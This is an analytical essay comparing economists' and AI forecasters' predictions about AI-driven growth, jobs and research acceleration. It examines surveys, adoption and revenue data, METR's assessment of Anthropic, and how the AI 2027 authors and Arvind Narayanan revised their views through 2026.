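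If AI progress is rapid, economists and AI experts both expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62 percent to 54 or 55 percent by 2050. If progress is slow, economists expect 59 percent. The difference between the two scenarios is about 4 percent of adults, or roughly 10 million people. Most of those who leave the workforce would stop looking for work, so they wouldn't count as unemployed. After rapid progress, economists expect unemployment of only 6 percent in 2050, and AI experts expect 8 percent.

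Economists and AI experts disagreed more about who would gain. The AI experts expected faster growth but lower median household income in 2050, $95,000 against the economists' $100,000, because they thought a smaller share of the economy's output would go to workers.

The heads of AI companies have gone much further. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. Economists have moved a little in that direction. In April 2026 Semafor quoted a New York Times report that they were "starting to take seriously the possibility" of disruption. Narayanan and Kapoor place their own expectations about jobs towards the aggressive end of economists' range. This is plausible, since they expect more and more jobs to become supervising AI, while the median economist in the survey gave an overall forecast of 5 percent unemployment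 in 2050.

### Profession and camp

One of the widest gaps in the published forecasts is between the economists Acemoglu and Korinek. AI Frontiers contrasts Acemoglu's forecast with Korinek's baseline AGI scenario, in which the economy grows 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent. It puts the difference in growth at 25-fold, but it divides one year of Korinek's growth by ten years of Acemoglu's gains, so the yearly gap is ten times larger. Korinek's 18 percent also assumes that AI could do all work within 20 years, and he has another scenario in which it never can.

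Acemoglu divides tasks into easy and hard, while Korinek ranks them on a scale of difficulty, on which checking a diagnosis is harder than checking a transcript. In Korinek's AGI scenarios, AI keeps moving on to harder tasks. AI Frontiers proposes a test based on pay. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay holds up, AI is automating only the easy tasks. If AI is moving on to harder tasks, pay gaps between occupations should narrow faster than retraining could explain.

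Most economists commit to neither position. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* asked panels of leading economists whether AI would bring a "substantial increase" in the growth of income per person over ten years. With responses weighted by confidence, 46 percent of the American panel agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed, and the European panel answered almost identically. The survey did not define "substantial", so an economist expecting half a percentage point of extra growth and one expecting ten points could both agree.

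Many people who work on AI expect gradual change, including the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. In Karger and colleagues' survey, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 3.1 percent or less in the late 2040s even after rapid AI progress, which is less than the median economist expected. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has said he doesn't expect growth of 30 percent a year in the next ten years, although his model produces it with some reasonable settings. He expects it later. He and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about one half, assuming that someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

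### Samples, wording and incentives

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147, about 3 percent, completed the survey. The participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of famous economists. Reweighting the answers for experience and region changed little, but it can't show whether people willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts think like those who declined. The label "AI experts" for the other group is also imprecise, since nearly half of them study policy. On the LEAP panel, computer scientists expected growth of 5.0 percent a year from 2025 to 2029 under rapid progress, compared with 3.0 percent among economists.

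The wording of a question can move forecasts by decades. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who typically gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about machines fully automating every occupation, they typically gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, yet the 69-year gap between the answers is larger than the gap between economists and AI researchers on most questions.

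Karger and colleagues showed survey respondents a chart of past growth beside each question, which may have pulled their answers towards past rates. They also asked respondents which scenario a panel of experts would pick in 2030, the same kind of wording that had led the Forecasting Research Institute to correct its first LEAP report.

The LEAP answers from February 2026 suggest that expecting faster AI progress may do little to change economists' growth forecasts. The median economist in LEAP gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the figure in the main survey, perhaps because AI had advanced in the meantime or because LEAP has different members. Their overall forecast for growth up to 2030 was still 2.5 percent, the same as in the main survey.

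In the main survey, Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour and offered $500 prizes for the best explanations, but they did not reward accurate forecasts. Employees of AI companies often own shares whose value depends on high expectations, and economists who predict something unprecedented risk looking foolish to colleagues. Either incentive could shift an honest answer.

EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether real American output per person will rise by at least 15 percent in a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against. At those odds, someone betting on the rise needs its chance to be above 20 percent to expect a profit. The survey implies a far lower chance, since even under rapid progress the median AI expert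 saw only a 10 percent chance of growth above 9.3 percent a year in the late 2040s.

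## How each side read the events of 2025 and 2026

If the two camps disagreed only about estimates, their views should have moved closer between April 2025 and December 2026, because both saw the same data. A disagreement about frameworks could have persisted, with each camp reading that data as confirmation of its own view. The AI 2027 team and Narayanan have commented on adoption, capabilities and automated research often enough that their statements can be compared with what happened.

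### The adoption figures of 2025

People who expect AI to spread unusually fast often point out that ChatGPT gained about 100 million users in the two months after its launch in late 2022. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, that figure measures deployment, not diffusion, because it doesn't show whether the users changed how they worked.

How each camp reads the 2024 study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite depends on the same distinction. In that study, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If 400 of a company's 1,000 employees use AI for one hour of a 40-hour week, 40 percent of the staff have adopted it, but they use it for only 1 percent of the company's working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the use in the study raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That is a quarter of the share of hours, so the estimate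 assumes that AI makes an hour of work about 25 percent more productive. On the same assumption, productivity at the company in the example would rise by 0.25 percent.

They also object to a popular comparison. Generative AI reached 40 percent of adults within two years, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. They point out that computers were expensive while chatbots can be free, and that the comparison leaves out how many hours people used each.

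The AI Futures Project quoted these figures without disputing them, but replied that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. The tariff rates that the White House announced in April 2025 matched what four popular AI models recommended to people who asked how to set them. The government denies using AI for this, but if a staffer did, one session would have been enough. The group prefers to look at how much people are willing to pay for AI. It also wrote of the usage figures that "all of these numbers are the lowest they will ever be".

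Each side prefers the measure that fits its account of how AI causes change. Narayanan and Kapoor want to explain the productivity of a whole economy, which depends on how many hours people spend working in a new way. AI 2027 is about what happens inside a few AI companies, governments and armies, so an average over all workers hardly matters to its story. Better data on those hours could therefore change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds about the economy while having almost no bearing on AI 2027.

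The distinction is harder to apply to doctors. Scott Alexander, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, thinks the finding that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions is about right. He and his colleagues often type in a treatment plan and ask whether the AI sees any problems with it. This is more than deployment, because the doctor now works differently. But the hospital may have the same staff, appointments and liability rules as before, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the gains to come from changing those. The disagreement is then about how much people gain from using AI before their organisations change. Researchers could estimate that by comparing hospitals where doctors use chatbots on their own initiative with hospitals that have redesigned their work around AI.

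### Usage, revenue and jobs by late 2026

By the end of 2026 more than a billion people used AI. This didn't trouble Narayanan, who said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that adaptation, the slowest of his four stages, "has not really started yet", even in software engineering, which adopted AI early.

Revenue is better evidence than user numbers, since companies seldom keep paying for something they don't use. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose.

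Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep growing this fast. Its growth has slowed. Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47 percent from the second quarter, after rising 144 percent the quarter before. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat in October and November, at an annual rate of about $50 billion.

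AI 2027 also predicted revenue. Early in 2026 the leading companies' revenue was about 80 percent of the predicted level, and it has since passed that level. That supports the AI Futures Project's reading of 2025, since people did go on to pay much more. But Anthropic and OpenAI together took in roughly $27 billion in the third quarter, about a tenth of a percent of world output that quarter. A technology early in its adoption could easily be that size, so Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the figure as well.

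On jobs, Narayanan argued in July that the data contradict the idea that the number of engineers falls as they become more productive. He and Kapoor had looked at companies that blamed layoffs on AI, and each one was under financial pressure. About ten years ago, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would soon be almost extinct, but their number has grown since then. The number of translators has stayed about the same, although AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago.

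In November 2026 Axios reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think companies stopped hiring instead of laying people off, and they name AI as a possible cause. AI can hardly have started the decline, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could not do most office work, but AI may explain some of what followed. The figures do little to decide between the camps, because Kokotajlo also expected the economy of 2027 to look like that of 2025, so his view did not depend on job losses in 2026.

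### What became of the shared forecasts

The November 2025 joint essay in Asterisk forecast that in early 2029 AI would "not be able to independently discover new science". If an AI independently discovers new science in 2026, the forecast will already be wrong, because AI will still have that ability in 2029.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it. In November, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used AI heavily to prove that blowup can also happen without an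 outside force. That month, mathematicians also obtained a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

Whether these results refute the forecast depends on the meaning of two of its words. The first is "independently". If it means that no person worked out the steps, the 10,000 agents appear to have met the standard, though Buckmaster disputes the credit. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If "independently" also means that the AI chose the question, the agents did not meet the standard, because mathematicians chose this one long ago.

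The other word is "science". Mathematicians don't need to run experiments, and a computer can check a finished proof line by line. Narayanan had said in July that AI is much better at tasks whose results someone can verify, and he allowed that it might already show creativity in narrow areas such as the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The 2026 proofs fit that pattern. In the CRUX study that same year, AI agents failed to write an acceptable paper on open-ended research questions, where no program could check whether an idea was good. But Narayanan had also said that language models seemed nowhere near the great flashes of human insight, and it is hard to call solving a Millennium Prize problem a narrow exception.

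The fairest reading is that the forecast was proved wrong about mathematics more than two years before its date, and is still undecided for sciences that need experiments. All five signed it, so all five underestimated AI, though some may have been more surprised than others. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI 2027 signatories had given such a discovery a 45 percent chance by early 2029, and Narayanan and Kapoor had given it 15 percent. Both numbers fit a forecast that it would probably not happen. Someone who had considered the two views equally likely should then give the AI 2027 view of AI's abilities a 75 percent chance of being right. The mathematical result is much weaker evidence about how fast hospitals and law firms will change.

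The forecast about benchmarks is coming true. By late 2026, AI had largely solved many of the standard tests of 2025. Both sides had made this forecast, so it favours neither.

The forecast about booking flights is different because no outcome can prove it wrong. The five wrote only that they would not be very surprised if AI were still unreliable at this in 2029, so even perfect performance by 2028 would not contradict them. Only the dates each side gave separately for fixing such flaws can turn out to be wrong. Narayanan still counts reliability among the main barriers, since he measured only a small improvement in it over two years in which accuracy rose steeply. To settle whether AI books flights reliably, someone would have to decide how often a human travel agent makes a serious mistake. If the answer is once in 1,000 bookings, an AI would need about 3,000 bookings in a row without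 a serious mistake to prove itself better, by the same arithmetic as for self-driving cars.

The AI 2027 team only barely agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and within a year they were no longer sure.

### How the AI 2027 authors revised their dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo had spent 2025 moving their dates later. In February 2026, they compared AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). At that pace, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. In July they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

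The average included things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, and it hid a weakness in the variable the scenario depends on most. By their own estimate, the speed-up people got from using AI was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project began moving its dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They were responding to data from new models, which had continued METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for that length from 5.5 months to 4.

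He also shortened the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete 80 percent of the time, from those that take a person three years to those that take one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new pace. So part of the revision came from his judgment of a single model, which Lifland or a sceptic might not share.

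In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved its forecasts only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the rest of the group, at that point gave a 50 percent chance that a *superhuman AI researcher* would exist before 2029. The term means an AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the best human research team in the world without AI. Three months later, the whole group expected one in 2027.

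### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many benchmarks.

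Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a likely range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. METR also guessed that about 80 percent of the current acceleration came from AI doing research, and called this guess very uncertain.

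Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Salvaggio is suspicious of the assessment. He describes it as commissioned by Anthropic and notes that it appeared shortly before the company's planned initial public offering. METR reports that it took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The timing doesn't make the estimate wrong. The redactions are a stronger reason for caution, because readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

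Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim covered "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear way to tell whether someone has reached it. Narayanan expects AI to improve fastest at these tasks.

### What the AI 2027 side made of it

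Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives personal opinions and calls it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. As with the multiplier in AI 2027, AI research speeds up only the algorithms, not the growth in computing power. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the whole to go twice as fast:

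½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress without extra computing power requires researchers to work nine (3²) times as fast. Cotra's rough final estimate is ten times, because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff say they now work about twelve times as fast with its internal models.

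The estimate depends heavily on the starting figure. The next table shows the results of the same steps for three of METR's values, using METR's guess that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. It leaves out the last adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall pace compared with before | Part of that pace due to AI | Pace of algorithms | Speed of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
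| 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 15 |

Narayanan's account of software work conflicts even with the top row. In the keynote he divided the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. He said that AI speeds up only the coding, which was about a third of the work to begin with. By Amdahl's law, engineers could work at most 1.5 times as fast even if AI made that third instantaneous. He thinks the other two parts are growing. If his division also describes Anthropic's researchers, they can't be working three times as fast, let alone ten. Either AI already helps them decide what to try, or Anthropic's scores have risen for other reasons, or the formula gives the wrong answer. This is a disagreement about numbers, and records of how researchers spend their days could narrow it.

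The AI 2027 team published its response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), on November 10. It took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In the team's scenario, AI doesn't speed up progress that much until five months later. Less than three months before the response, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4 percent. The team then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

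| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | Around July to September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the extra speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
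| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the figure of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Lifland and his coauthors all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down. They put the chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, depending on the person. In January, Lifland's median forecast for such AI was the start of 2035. Anyone at the top of the range can no longer agree with the joint forecast that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. The group now calls it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI.

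The group doesn't know why its model was wrong. It looked at changes to the model's settings and structure but was "unable to come to strong conclusions". The methods in the table aren't independent evidence, since nearly all extend recent data from one company. The group also admits that staff may exaggerate their own speed-up. If METR's figure of 1.4 is closer to the truth, most of these dates would move later.

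Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 model of automated research, drew a more limited conclusion from METR's assessment. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) is much more confident than before that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Better AI now seems to be giving companies more research labour much faster than he had thought, but it is less clear whether more labour will keep producing more progress. The pace of progress has about doubled without a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strictest bottleneck views he has seen economists hold. A shortage could still appear at a fivefold or tenfold speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's main conclusions that it saw no bottleneck in the way,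 but that observation is about the present speed.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated, meaning a pace at least twice the fastest the company had sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra judged from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On November 10, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models.

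### What would change Narayanan's mind

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that recursive self-improvement (in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*) or strong AGI within a decade (in the joint essay) would count against their view. In July 2026 Narayanan told machine learning researchers at ICML that the framework was correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of one.

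In the same talk, though, he made the condition harder to meet. He said a company's announcement that its AI had built its own successor might mean only a kind of automatic tuning, or it might mean that AI had replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas feed into new systems. METR's findings lie somewhere between these, since AI is doing far more than automatic tuning but people still direct the work. He also said that no event in a laboratory could put everyone out of work, because that depends on what happens outside. So recursive self-improvement would refute him only if its effects on the world also looked very different from those of earlier technologies.

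This follows from his causal picture and is not an evasion, but it means METR could hardly have found anything at Anthropic that would count decisively against him. In his September reply to Anthropic's chart of its automated work, he had already explained why faster research need not become a closed loop. He also called his reasons for thinking humanlike AI is still a long way off "just hypotheses" and said they needed testing, which is why his group was running experiments in AI research.

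In October he made the case to a wider audience in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. The title comes from a distinction in the Knight Institute essay, and the episode's description gives his 2025 view that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies that people have a road map for dealing with it.

### Who moved

AI 2027's forecasts moved a few years later in 2025 and then several years earlier in 2026. Each time, the forecasters explained which data had changed their estimates and by how much. Critics can object to how much weight they put on one company and on evidence that outsiders can't see, but people revise their forecasts in this way when they treat a dispute as one about estimates.

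Narayanan's views also changed, but the change is harder to measure because he gives no probabilities. He now pays more attention to recursive self-improvement, which brings him closer to AI 2027 on what governments should watch. He has not moved towards its dates, and he still expects organisations to need decades to adapt.

As a result, the two sides were further apart on dates in November 2026 than a year earlier. The wider gap doesn't make this a worldview dispute, since both sides changed their views of AI's abilities in the same direction, though by different amounts. Neither has changed its reading of the evidence on adoption since 2025, and both readings are still consistent with a billion users and a large rise in revenue.

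The next year will test AI 2027 more than it tests Narayanan's view. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027 and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, the failure of AI 2027's most confident forecast will need an explanation. If one does exist, the following years will be the first direct test of Narayanan's claim that events in a laboratory can't quickly change everyone's work.
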